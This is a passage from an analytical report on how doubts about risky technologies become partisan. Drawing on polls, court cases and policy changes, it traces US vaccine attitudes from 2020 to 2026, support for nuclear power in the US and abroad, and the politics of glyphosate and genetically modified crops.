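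The first ten people in each world of the experiments were also ordinary participants assigned at random, so any difference between one world's first ten and another's was due to chance. Outside the experiments, early speakers have reasons for speaking. Union leaders challenged the Fermi reactor because they already opposed the private nuclear programme, and biologists raised the alarm about radiation partly because they studied living things. If values and interests decide who speaks first, early statements will usually push opinion in the direction it was already leaning. The experiments show that different early speakers could have produced a different division, but not how likely such people were to speak first.

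Unlike the first ten participants, leaders can repeat themselves, reach millions of people at once and speak for a party that voters already trust. They also face opponents, whereas nobody in Macy's experiment could organise against the majority. Participants never spoke to one another, and no news or advertising reached them during the survey. Macy and colleagues think that conversation would have made social influence much stronger, and that news and campaigns reinforce cascades. But campaigns can also reverse cascades, as Swedish Conservatives and Liberals did among their own supporters once they were in government.

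It is also uncertain whether small accidents matter as much in a whole country as in a group of 230. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) revisits the sociologist Mark Granovetter's well-known model of a riot, in which each of 100 people joins once a certain number of others have. If one person will join alone, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99, everyone joins. If the person who needs one other is replaced by someone who needs two, the riot stops at one person.

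Macy and Evtushenko then let the simulated people sometimes join too early or hold back too long. This removed most of the unpredictability, especially in larger groups, because a gap in the sequence of people joining no longer stopped everyone after it. The result suggests that a large population, in which people often act unexpectedly, could depend less on any one early speaker than a small, orderly group does. The model is about whether people act at all, so it does not overturn the finding that parties can swap sides.

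None of the worlds had an accident or an epidemic. Such events can disrupt an existing division, as Chernobyl did in Austria, or make an early speaker's warning more persuasive.

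## Vaccines since the pandemic, 2020–2026

Doubt about vaccines became mainly Republican between 2020 and 2024, although a Republican administration had paid for the first Covid vaccines. In July 2024, 63% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. Among all adults, the share who said this had fallen from 58% in December 2019 to 40%, while the share who called vaccination not very or not at all important had risen from 6% to 12%. Gallup carried out this poll a month before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. joined the Republican side by endorsing Donald Trump.

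### Doubts before there was a vaccine

In May 2020 Trump's administration started Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $10 billion on developing Covid vaccines and on buying doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Some of the earliest prominent doubts came from Democrats. Kamala Harris, the party's candidate for vice president, said in October 2020 that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it, but not on Trump's word. Krupenkin had found more scepticism about vaccines in whichever party did not hold the presidency, which also gave reason to expect doubts among Democrats.

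Republicans' opinion of vaccines fell instead. Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2021), in *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy*, surveyed the same Americans every month from March to August 2020, starting before any state had issued a stay-at-home order. They recruited 1,018 people through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and 608 to 762 of them answered each later survey. On a seven-point scale, attitudes to a future Covid vaccine averaged 5.4 among Democrats and 4.6 among Republicans in March. Democrats' attitudes then stayed level while Republicans' declined, and the two trends imply a gap of about 1.4 points by August. The gap in intentions to get a flu shot roughly doubled, from 0.5 points to 1.1. Attitudes to vaccination in general worsened in both parties, but about twice as fast among Republicans.

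Fridman and colleagues classified people by the party they named in March, so party switching cannot explain these changes. Their volunteers were younger than American adults overall, so the shift among all adults may have been larger or smaller.

Mandates cannot explain the shift either, because there was no Covid vaccine to require. Simple distrust of the federal government doesn't explain it, because Republicans trusted that government more than Democrats did while Trump was president. Democrats saw the virus as a greater threat than Republicans did, and the gap widened over time. People who think a disease is mild have less reason to want a vaccine against it, but that would not explain the decline in intentions to get a flu shot. Fridman and colleagues suspect that differences in people's news sources and social circles also contributed, but they cannot show this with their data.

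### The conflict over mandates

The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first Covid vaccines in December 2020, and most Americans got access to them under Joe Biden, who made promoting them a central policy. Trump continued to claim credit for the vaccines, which had been developed under his administration, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed. The students in Cohen's study had followed a party whose members in Congress almost all agreed, whereas Republicans in 2021 heard Trump recommend the vaccine while conservative broadcasters and some Republican officials questioned it.

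In September 2021 Biden announced that companies with at least 100 employees would have to make their workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests. He also ordered vaccination for federal employees and most health-care workers. The next month Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, banned all organisations in the state, including private companies, from requiring the vaccine. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large companies but allowed the one for health-care workers.

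Republican opposition soon extended to other vaccines. Motta (2023) reports in *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* that dozens of Republican attorneys general challenged Covid vaccine mandates in court. In Idaho, the Republican legislator Ron Nate proposed a bill that would have treated mandates for any vaccine as a form of assault. It failed, but several politicians in the state introduced similar ones, and Motta describes the bills as a direct response to Biden's workplace rules.

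As in earlier disputes over school requirements, people could oppose a mandate without doubting the vaccine. Trump, for example, recommended the vaccine but opposed Biden's vaccine rules.

### From one vaccine to the others

*How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) reports four Pew surveys that asked the same questions about the MMR vaccine. The most recent, in October 2025, covered 5,111 adults. The party figures include independents who lean towards a party, as in earlier Pew surveys.

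| Opinion | June 2016 | October 2019 | March 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public schools should require the MMR vaccine: Republicans | 79% | 79% | 57% | 52% |
| Public schools should require the MMR vaccine: Democrats | 83% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| The benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks: all adults | 88% | 88% | 88% | 84% |

The partisan gap in support for school vaccine requirements grew from 7 points in 2019 to 34 in 2025 because Republican support fell. Most of the drop came between October 2019 and March 2023. Pew did not ask the question between those dates, so its figures cannot separate the effect of Biden's mandates from that of the earlier fights over masks and closed schools.

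Opinions of the vaccine itself changed later than opinions about requiring it. By March 2023, Republican support for the school requirement had fallen sharply, but the share of all adults who thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks had not changed. Much of the 13-point Republican decline on that question since 2016 therefore probably came after March 2023. This suggests that many Republicans turned against the requirement first and became more doubtful about the vaccine afterwards, although Pew interviewed different people each time, so it cannot show that the same individuals did both.

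Gallup's question about vaccines in general showed a larger change, with the share of Republicans who thought vaccines more dangerous than the diseases they prevent more than doubling between 2019 and 2024. Respondents in 2019 would have thought of measles or flu shots, while many in 2024 probably thought of the Covid vaccine. This difference in what people had in mind may explain some of the apparent spread of doubt to childhood vaccines.

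Questions about particular vaccines avoid that problem. In January 2026, the health research organisation KFF asked 1,426 adults whether they were confident in the safety of three vaccines. The table compares their answers with responses to three of the survey questions from October 2025 that Yam and colleagues report. The two surveys used different answer scales, so small differences between their results mean little.

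| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that Covid vaccines are safe (KFF) | 28% | 79% | 51 |
| Confident that flu vaccines are safe (KFF) | 52% | 82% | 30 |
| Confident that hepatitis B vaccines are safe (KFF) | 61% | 85% | 24 |
| Highly confident that childhood vaccines have had enough safety testing (Pew) | 35% | 74% | 39 |
| Highly confident that the childhood schedule is safe (Pew) | 32% | 71% | 39 |
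| The benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks (Pew) | 78% | 92% | 14 |

The gap is widest for the Covid vaccine and narrowest for the MMR vaccine, as one would expect if doubt spread to other vaccines from the Covid vaccine, which the parties had fought over. The hepatitis B result is surprising because that vaccine had caused little controversy before. But federal officials had removed it from the routine schedule just before KFF asked about it, which may have raised new doubts.

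There is less evidence that thinking about the Covid vaccine causes people to doubt other vaccines. Motta looked for it in a federal database where anyone can report a suspected side effect. He compared reports about MMR vaccines from the eight most Republican and the eight most Democratic states from 2006 to autumn 2022. People in the Republican states had always filed more reports per person, and the difference grew after Covid vaccines became widely available in March 2021. Only one of his four statistical tests was significant by the usual standard. News coverage had also made the database much better known by then, so people may have filed more reports without becoming more afraid. Motta calls the evidence preliminary and recommends surveys that repeatedly ask the same people about Covid and other vaccines. He warns that few such surveys may have begun before the Covid vaccines arrived.

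*No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements* describes an experiment that tested the idea directly. Some participants read messages in favour of flu vaccination that also mentioned the Covid vaccine. The mention had little effect on their attitudes to the flu vaccine, which depended mainly on whether they had already had a flu shot. One short message is a weak test of what years of argument might do, particularly if people had already connected the two vaccines. But the result counts against a simple version of the idea, that any reminder of Covid damages confidence in other vaccines.

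### What parents did

Parents' behaviour has changed less than Republican opinion. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,700 parents by KFF and *The Washington Post*, 90% called the MMR vaccine important for children in their community and 84% were confident that it was safe. For the HPV vaccine, 76% of Democratic parents with a child aged nine or over said the child had received it or probably would, compared with 51% of Republican parents (Medical Economics, 2025). This partisan gap may be older than the pandemic, because some parents still gave the moral and religious objections that others had raised in 2007.

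Vaccination rates by state are harder to interpret. Reuters examined records from 13 states and New York City and found that vaccination of young children fell more in 2025 than in any year of the pandemic or since, according to its analysis in Ya Libnan's *How Kennedy let measles run wild in America* (2026). In Utah, a heavily Republican state, the share of toddlers with seven recommended vaccines fell by 2.4 percentage points to 69.6%, compared with a drop of 0.8 points in 2024. Reuters did not compare Republican and Democratic areas. Measles cases are not a reliable measure of partisan differences either, since several outbreaks began among Amish, Mennonite and fundamentalist Mormon communities that had refused vaccines for decades.

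### Kennedy changes sides

Kennedy was a Democrat during the years when Republican support for school requirements fell most. His organisation, Children's Health Defense, gained many followers during the pandemic, and in January 2022 he spoke at a large rally in Washington against vaccine mandates. He entered the Democratic presidential primary against Biden in April 2023 and left it in October to run as an independent. In August 2024 he suspended his campaign and endorsed Trump, who nominated him as health secretary after winning the election. The Senate confirmed him in February 2025 by 52 votes to 48. Every Democrat voted against him, as did one Republican, Mitch McConnell, who had survived polio as a child.

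By 2023, a politician who questioned vaccines had little to gain among Democrats, 85% of whom supported the school rule, while Republicans were divided. Even Kennedy's original complaint, that drug companies had corrupted medical science, had become more common on the right. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 45% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats thought that companies' interests influenced research on childhood vaccines most of the time. Kennedy had made that accusation for almost twenty years as an environmentalist on the left, but he gained a party's support for it only after Republican voters had come to agree with him.

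Trump also stood to gain from the alliance. A few percent of voters supported Kennedy, enough to matter in a close election, and his allies included campaigners on food and pesticides whom Republicans had rarely attracted.

### Federal and state decisions, 2025–2026

Kennedy began with the Covid vaccine and the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues national vaccine recommendations. According to The Independent's *A rundown of recent Trump administration vaccine policy changes*, he announced in May 2025 that the CDC would stop recommending Covid shots for healthy children and pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee and chose their successors. The new committee soon advised against flu shots containing thimerosal, the preservative Kennedy had attacked in 2005. By 2025, only about 5% of American flu shots contained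 it. The American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew from the process and said it would continue to publish its own vaccine schedule.

The changes then reached older vaccines. In September 2025 the committee recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of immunizations it recommended for every child from 17 to 11 (CBS News, *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*). A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the new schedule. On 29 May Trump signed an order telling agencies to align their policies with the study behind that schedule, although his administration had seemed to be turning towards less divisive subjects such as healthy eating (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Trump tells agencies to align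 with study*).

Trump went further in August. His order, which therandomarchivist reposted in *New U.S. "Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations"*, advises states to reconsider which vaccines their schools require and commits federal programmes to "maximal parental choice". It still recommends the HPV vaccine, which Republicans had fought over in 2007 and 2011, for all children. Trump also gave officials 90 days to plan for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots, but Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline* reported in November that they would probably miss the deadline.

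On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization ruled that the United States had lost its measles elimination status, according to PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026). Kennedy's department told critics that vaccination rates had been falling for years before he took office. Gulf News' *Measles resurgence ends elimination status in the US and Mexico* adds that Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs the same day and that Canada had lost its status in 2025. American party politics therefore cannot be the only cause of the disease's return.

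States set school vaccine requirements, and their policies have diverged. In September 2025, Florida's Republican administration announced plans to end all school vaccine mandates in the state. The same month, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations. The conservative states of Mississippi and West Virginia had once allowed no religious or personal exemptions. A federal judge ordered Mississippi to accept religious exemptions in 2023, and West Virginia's Republican governor, Patrick Morrisey, ordered his state to do so in January 2025, which led to a long court fight.

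### Did voters follow Kennedy?

The dates suggest that Republican voters changed their minds about mandates before Kennedy could lead them as a politician. Republican support for school vaccine requirements fell 27 points between 2019 and 2025, and 22 of those points came before he announced his campaign against Biden. Republicans' trust in the CDC also fell early. According to KFF figures reported by BenefitsPRO (2026), about four in ten Republicans trusted the agency on vaccines in January 2026, about the same as in 2023 and less than half the share that trusted it on the coronavirus in 2020.

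Kennedy may still have influenced these voters while he was a Democrat. Reuters describes him as arguably the country's most influential vaccine sceptic during the pandemic, and people can share a campaigner's posts or attend a rally without caring which party he belongs to. The timing rules out only that Republicans changed their minds because he had joined their side.

His time in office appears to have changed Democrats' trust in the CDC more than Republicans'. In January 2026, 55% of Democrats trusted the agency on vaccines, down nine points in a few months, compared with 43% of Republicans (KFF, 2026). Republicans had responded to the change of government, but only briefly. CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls* reported in April 2025 that their trust in vaccine information from government health agencies had risen by about 10 points since 2023,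 but their trust in the CDC showed no sign of this gain by January 2026. Democrats continued to support vaccines but lost trust in the officials in charge of them.

On newer questions, some Republicans do seem to take their opinions from the administration. Few people are likely to have had a view on how many diseases a national schedule should cover before officials cut the number. Among Republicans who had heard of the cut, 47% thought it would be good for children's health, 23% thought it would be bad and 20% were unsure, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. Among Democrats who had heard of it, 83% thought it would be bad. Kennedy may also have contributed to the later decline in Republicans' view of the MMR vaccine. By June 2026, two-thirds of adults had heard, though not necessarily believed, the false claim that researchers had proved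 that MMR vaccines cause autism, according to KFF's (2026) update on vaccine myths.

Some Republican politicians followed their voters. In 2021 Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, urged people to take the Covid vaccine and accused conservative commentators who opposed it of "literally killing their supporters". Ya Libnan reported that he said little about vaccination during his state's measles outbreak of 2025 and 2026, when many residents still resented Covid measures. His health commissioner said this was because medical experts were more effective messengers than elected officials. That explanation may be sincere, but the change also fits Zaller's later view that politicians choose which cues to give by guessing what voters will want.

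### What the order of events explains

The partisan division over vaccines grew out of a conflict over how to respond to the pandemic, which the mandates of 2021 turned into a dispute about vaccines and compulsion. The early campaigners against vaccines did not determine which party would come to doubt them. The best-known campaigners came from the left, and for two decades their warnings persuaded few people in either party. Republicans became suspicious of the pandemic vaccine even though Trump endorsed it, and Harris's doubts about a Trump vaccine did not make Democrats suspicious for long.

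Conservative opposition to mandates may have made this outcome likely before the pandemic. Republicans already supported required vaccination less than Democrats did in 2014, and activists were using civil liberties arguments before Covid. Fridman and colleagues also found that Republicans were less favourable to vaccines in general in March 2020, before the first lockdown. On this view, any large dispute about compulsory vaccination would have put Republicans on the side of refusal, whoever spoke first.

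That argument is convincing about mandates. Nothing in the record suggests that Democrats could easily have rejected them while Republicans imposed them. It is less convincing about safety, because Republicans had been somewhat less supportive of mandates for at least five years without becoming much more afraid of vaccines. That might not have changed if the epidemic had been milder or the vaccination campaign had relied on persuasion.

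Republican attitudes began to worsen in the spring of 2020, when Trump was president and the vaccine did not exist, so the mandates do not fully explain the partisan gap either. No study has followed the same people from before the pandemic through the dispute over Biden's rules, so nobody can say how much of the gap the mandates caused. Without them, Republicans would probably still have become the more doubtful party, but by a smaller margin and perhaps only about Covid vaccines.

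## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, 2016–2026

Democrats owned doubts about nuclear power long before Republicans took up doubts about vaccines. Since about 2020, many Democratic leaders have tried to drop their party's doubts about nuclear power. Voters in both parties have become much more favourable to reactors, so the gap between them has not narrowed. In 2016, doubts about genetically modified crops did not belong to either party's voters, but the health movement that followed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. into Trump's administration could have changed that.

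### American support for reactors

Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants in spring 2025, up from 43% in 2020. Support rose by 16 percentage points among Republicans, to 69%, and by 15 points among Democrats, to 52%, which widened the partisan gap from 16 points to 17. The gap was 13 points in 2016, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025).

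The table compares these results with other questions. The later Pew figures come from *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). The Gallup figures come from *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy* (2022), *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). The party figures include independents who lean towards a party, except those on using nuclear energy.

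| Opinion | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew) | 2016 | 51% | 38% | 13 |
| | 2020 | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| | 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew) | 2022 | 42% | 32% | 10 |
| | 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 |
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2022 | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| | 2025 | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 2026 | 52% | 42% | 10 |

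The gap did not shrink on any of the three questions with earlier figures. It grew by seven points on Gallup's question, but that could be chance, since Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people. It grew by six points on Pew's question about government encouragement, and chance is a less likely explanation there because Pew interviewed 3,524 adults in March 2026.

In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), 84% of both Democrats and Republicans said it was important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to provide affordable electricity. ecoAmerica campaigns on climate change, and the shares may have been equal because its question combined nuclear power, which Republicans like more, with wind and solar, which Democrats like more. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 81% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans wanted more emphasis on wind. But when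 ecoAmerica asked about converting old coal plants to nuclear power, without mentioning wind or solar, 78% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats were in favour, so the partisan gap on nuclear power seems to depend on what people imagine a reactor replacing.

Americans' views on nuclear power still differ more by sex than by party, as they did in the 1970s. Pew found in 2025 that 74% of men and 44% of women favoured more nuclear plants, and that men were more favourable than women in both parties. More men than women vote Republican, but this explains little of the 17-point gap between the parties. If the share of men were ten points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, the 30-point difference between the sexes would account for only about three of those 17 points.

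Support for reactors can rise without people becoming less afraid of them. In Pew's survey, 40% of respondents who favoured more plants gave clean or low-carbon power as their main reason and 13% mentioned safety, while 44% of opponents mentioned safety. De Kirby and Nordhaus found that the perceived benefits of nuclear power predicted support better than its perceived dangers, and that over the long term opinion followed perceptions of energy scarcity. ecoAmerica reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, but its published summary does not compare the parties on this.

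Energy scarcity would also explain why opinion in both parties moved in the same direction. Gallup recorded its only majority against nuclear energy, 54%, in 2016, when petrol was cheap, and support grew after inflation rose in 2021. Pew ran its 2026 survey a few weeks into a war with Iran that had raised fuel prices. Republicans and Democrats pay the same prices, so an energy shortage should make reactors more attractive to both without changing which party likes them less.

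### Democratic leaders change course

The Democratic platform of 2020 promised to use all zero-carbon technologies, including "existing and advanced nuclear". American Nuclear Society's *After decades, Democrats' platform endorses nuclear energy* (2020) cites the journalist Robert Bryce's observation that this was the party's first favourable mention of nuclear power since 1972. The party changed its position because of climate change, as reactors emit no carbon dioxide while they run. Joe Biden's administration then offered $6 billion to keep existing plants open and adopted a goal of tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. But the party did not publicise its new position, and Bryce (2024), in *Where Are The Pro-Nuclear Democrats?*, complained that the next platform left nuclear energy out.

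Polls differ on how much Democratic voters followed. The American Nuclear Society's *Support for nuclear energy grows with climate change concerns* describes a survey by Bisconti Research, which has long polled for the nuclear industry. Bisconti found that Biden and Trump voters supported nuclear energy about equally, and it attributed rises in Democratic support in 2010 and 2021 to endorsements by Obama and Biden. In Gallup's March 2022 poll, support was still 21 points lower among Democrats than among Republicans, about the average gap for the previous two decades.

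The climate argument had also failed to persuade most Americans who worried a great deal about climate change. In the same Gallup poll, only 34% of them favoured nuclear energy, compared with 70% of those who worried little or not at all. Environmental groups may have taught people who have long worried about the environment to fear reactors, and a president's endorsement does little to offset decades of that message. Some Democrats did change their minds soon afterwards. Pew found that all of the increase since 2022 in Democratic support for government encouragement of nuclear power came between 2022 and 2023. That timing fits a response to Biden, but energy prices had also jumped in 2022.

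Politicians in Washington came much closer to agreement on nuclear power than voters did. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which speeds up licensing of new kinds of reactor and lowers the fees their developers pay to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Senate Republicans voted for it 43 to 0 and Democrats 44 to 1, with one independent in favor and one against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 200*). House Republicans voted for it 195 to 12 and Democrats 198 to 1 (ProPublica, *House Vote 194*). The act passed as part of a popular bill on firefighting grants, so these votes overstate agreement on reactors alone, and the House Republicans who voted no may have objected to the grants.

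Each party had its own reasons. Picon (2024), in *How a nuclear bill became this Congress' first big energy win*, reports that jobs and energy security persuaded many Republicans, while Democrats could also present the bill as climate policy. *Carper, Capito, Whitehouse Applaud Senate Passage of Nuclear Energy Bill* (2024), from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office, called it a victory for both the climate and energy security. The parties could support the bill without agreeing about the danger, which remained disputed. The act told the commission to make sure that licensing does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Edward Markey of Massachusetts, the only Democratic senator to vote no, said this put "promotion over protection". Bernie Sanders also voted no. *Senator Markey floor remarks on ADVANCE Act* (2024), from Markey's office, adds that he had voted for the firefighting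 bill the year before, when it contained nothing about reactors.

Near-unanimity in Congress had not begun to close the partisan gap among voters within a year or two, as it should have if voters took their views of reactors directly from party leaders. Voters may not have noticed the agreement, since De Kirby and Nordhaus found that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks. The agreement also gave voters less to learn from than the party split of the 1970s and 1980s. Reporters had covered that split for years, whereas the 2024 agreement was part of a bill about fire departments.

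### States, data centres and Trump

State governments provide a harder test than Congress, because a governor who approves a reactor has to find a site for it. *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* (Kaufman, 2026) lists six states that have fully repealed their bans on new plants since 2016. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia went first, all with Republican legislatures at the time. Illinois and New Jersey, both under Democrats, followed in 2026, so Democratic states were changing in the same direction as Republican ones, several years later. *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* (World Nuclear News, 2026) lists eight states that still have long-standing moratoria. All eight voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

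In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker had vetoed a similar repeal in 2023. According to American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026), he accepted this one as part of a broad energy law meant to lower bills and strengthen the grid. New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill, who had promised new reactors in her campaign, signed a law in July 2026 to obtain at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, roughly one large reactor. WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Launching Procurement Process for New Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that both houses passed it unanimously. The law protects customers from paying for a plant before it produces electricity, a practice Nader criticized utilities for in 1974.

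Electricity demand did much to change Democratic governors' minds. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) describes governors of both parties trying to keep up with demand, much of it from data centres, while federal money for wind and solar runs out. The political scientist Barry Rabe told Tomich that the billions of dollars the Trump administration was offering for nuclear power probably attracted Democrats too. Any governor would want enough electricity and federal money, whatever their party had said about reactors in 1980. Technology companies even want to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

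Some Democrats and old campaigners on the left still oppose nuclear power. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026) reports that while Governor Kathy Hochul of New York raised the state's target from one gigawatt to five, Kevin Parker, a Democratic state senator, planned a bill to halt nuclear projects for two years. In September 2026 the governors of New England met in Lowell, Massachusetts, to promote nuclear power. Beyond Nuclear International's *Governors take a nuclear wrong turn* (2026) shows protesters outside from the Clamshell Alliance, which had led mass occupations of a reactor site in New Hampshire in the 1970s. The accompanying article raised a new objection related to AI, rejecting the idea that data centres created an urgent need for power.

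Trump's methods could also revive the dispute over safety. Utah Public Radio's *Americans are split on local nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy removed hundreds of pages of rules for test reactors without telling the public, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost hundreds of staff, especially safety experts. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, said he had no confidence in the department's oversight. Democrats could accept this criticism and still favour reactors, but an accident at a fast-tracked plant would give them an obvious reason to turn against the technology again. The recent growth in Republican support was not a reaction to Trump's fast-tracking, because both 2025 surveys took place before he signed his four orders on nuclear power that May.

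Support for nuclear power is still weaker when the plant would be local. In March 2026, 59% of Republicans told Gallup they would favour a nuclear plant in their area, while 59% of Democrats said they would oppose one. Overall, 53% were opposed, down from 63% in 2005. The partisan gap on local plants is 19 points, nearly twice the gap on how much the country should emphasise nuclear power, so Democratic governors may find their voters less supportive once developers name the towns where they plan to build.

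### Parties that changed position abroad

Australia has never had a nuclear power station, and federal law forbids one. In June 2024 the opposition Coalition, an alliance of the centre-right Liberal and National parties under Peter Dutton, promised to build seven nuclear plants on the sites of coal-fired ones. The Labor prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the plan a "fantasy", according to The Nightly's *Atom split*. He criticised it for leaving out the costs and argued that Australia should use its sun and wind.

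Before the announcement, the idea was fairly popular. The Nightly's *Peter Dutton went nuclear with the boldest pitch from an opposition leader* cites a February 2024 Newspoll in which 55% supported small modular reactors as a replacement for coal. In a Lowy Institute poll that year, 61% supported using nuclear power alongside other sources and 37% opposed it. After the announcement, Newspoll asked about the Coalition's own proposal, which 42% backed and 45% opposed, according to The Nightly's *Newspoll*.

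The two Newspoll questions differ, so the fall from 55% to 42% does not show that Australians became more afraid of reactors. Some probably liked the technology but disliked the plan, its cost or the politicians who proposed it. The answers by age suggest that the politicians mattered. In February, support was highest among people aged 18 to 34, at 65%. In the later poll, opposition was higher among people under 50 than among those over 65. Older Australians are more likely to vote for the Coalition, so this pattern fits with people having begun to treat nuclear power as a Coalition policy. They could also have been reacting to the change from small reactors to large government-owned plants.

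Labor won the May 2025 election easily, and Dutton lost his own seat. The Nationals then briefly left the Coalition, partly because they wanted a firm commitment to nuclear power. About a year after the election, a poll commissioned by WePlanet Australia, which favours nuclear power, found 44% in support, 27% opposed and 29% undecided. The group says opposition was at its lowest since the pollster began asking in 2009, and had fallen fastest in the year after the campaign. National totals cannot show whether Labor and Coalition voters had moved apart, but the fall in opposition suggests that the dispute had raised opposition only while it was in the news.

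Germany's Christian Democrats changed their position on nuclear power twice. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's centre-right government abandoned its plan to keep reactors running longer and agreed with the Social Democrats and Greens to close them all by 2022. By the time the last three closed in April 2023, the Christian Democrats were in opposition and objected. A poll for the broadcaster ARD that month found that 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Most Christian Democrat supporters opposed it, while most Green supporters approved. Their voters were still divided twelve years after the parties had agreed on the closures, though the energy shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had probably widened the divide.

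Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party grew out of the movement against one-party rule and opposed nuclear power from its founding in 1986. The Nationalists, who had built the island's reactors while they ruled alone, supported nuclear power. The last reactor closed in May 2025 under a Democratic Progressive government. In a referendum that August, about 74% voted to restart it if regulators found it safe, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. The governing party had asked its supporters to vote no, and many people did not vote, so the result overstates support for restarting the reactor. But in a 2018 referendum, 59% had already voted to repeal the deadline for ending nuclear power. Public opinion shifted while the two parties kept the positions they had held for decades.

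### Glyphosate and the movement around Kennedy

Fear of modified food has risen in the United States since 2016. In a 2018 Pew survey, 49% of Americans said it was worse for health than other food, up from 39% in 2016. But presidents of both parties continued to support the crops. Trump signed an order in 2019 to simplify their regulation. His administration also wrote the rules for disclosing "bioengineered" ingredients under the 2016 law, and companies had to comply from 2022, under Biden. When Mexico's left-wing government tried to keep modified corn out of tortillas, Biden's trade officials challenged the policy and won in December 2024.

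Before joining Trump's coalition, Kennedy was one of the lawyers for a California school groundskeeper who blamed his cancer on glyphosate, Monsanto's best-selling weedkiller. In 2018 a jury awarded the man $289 million, which the courts later cut to about $20 million. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate probably carcinogenic in 2015, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer. Most American soybeans and corn carry a gene that lets them survive glyphosate, so people often object to the chemical and the crops together. But the risks are different, because farmers also spray glyphosate on unmodified crops, and many modified plants were not engineered to survive it.

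In office, Kennedy gave way to farmers on pesticides. In May 2025 a commission he led named glyphosate among the chemicals that might harm children. Farm groups protested, and Kennedy told senators the same week that he would do nothing to endanger corn growers who depended on glyphosate. The commission's strategy in September proposed no new limits on pesticides. In February 2026 Trump used emergency defence powers to promote American production of glyphosate. Kennedy defended the order, which angered many of his followers.

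Republican lawmakers were divided as well. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, wanted protection from lawsuits over its alleged failure to warn customers about cancer. Republican-controlled North Dakota and Georgia passed laws granting it in 2025, but similar bills failed in the Republican legislatures of Iowa and Missouri. House Republicans put a related provision into a spending bill. Kennedy's supporters joined Democrats such as Chellie Pingree of Maine in opposing the provision, and Congress dropped it in January 2026. The dispute is between two groups in the same coalition, much like the one between unions and environmentalists among Democrats in the 1970s. The farmers have won most of it so far, at least in the White House.

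State food laws also offer little evidence that Republicans have taken up doubts about modified crops. West Virginia banned several food dyes in 2025 and Texas required warnings on foods with certain additives, but neither law was about genetic modification. California, a Democratic state, had already banned four additives in 2023. The closest thing to a Republican law against modified food is a Tennessee law from 2024, before Kennedy endorsed Trump, that classifies any food containing a vaccine as a drug. Its sponsor pointed to researchers in California who were trying to grow vaccines in lettuce, though nobody was selling such lettuce. The bill drew on suspicion of vaccines more than on any existing worry about crops, which shows how a doubt already held by one political side could spread to a related technology.

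No survey since Kennedy joined the administration appears to have found a partisan gap in the belief that genetically modified food is unsafe. Older surveys found none either, but they can't show what his supporters think now. Republican voters may have become more suspicious of food companies and pesticides without extending that suspicion to genetic modification. They have also heard mixed messages, since the party's best-known critic of glyphosate has defended a policy to produce more of it.

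### Gene editing in the European Parliament

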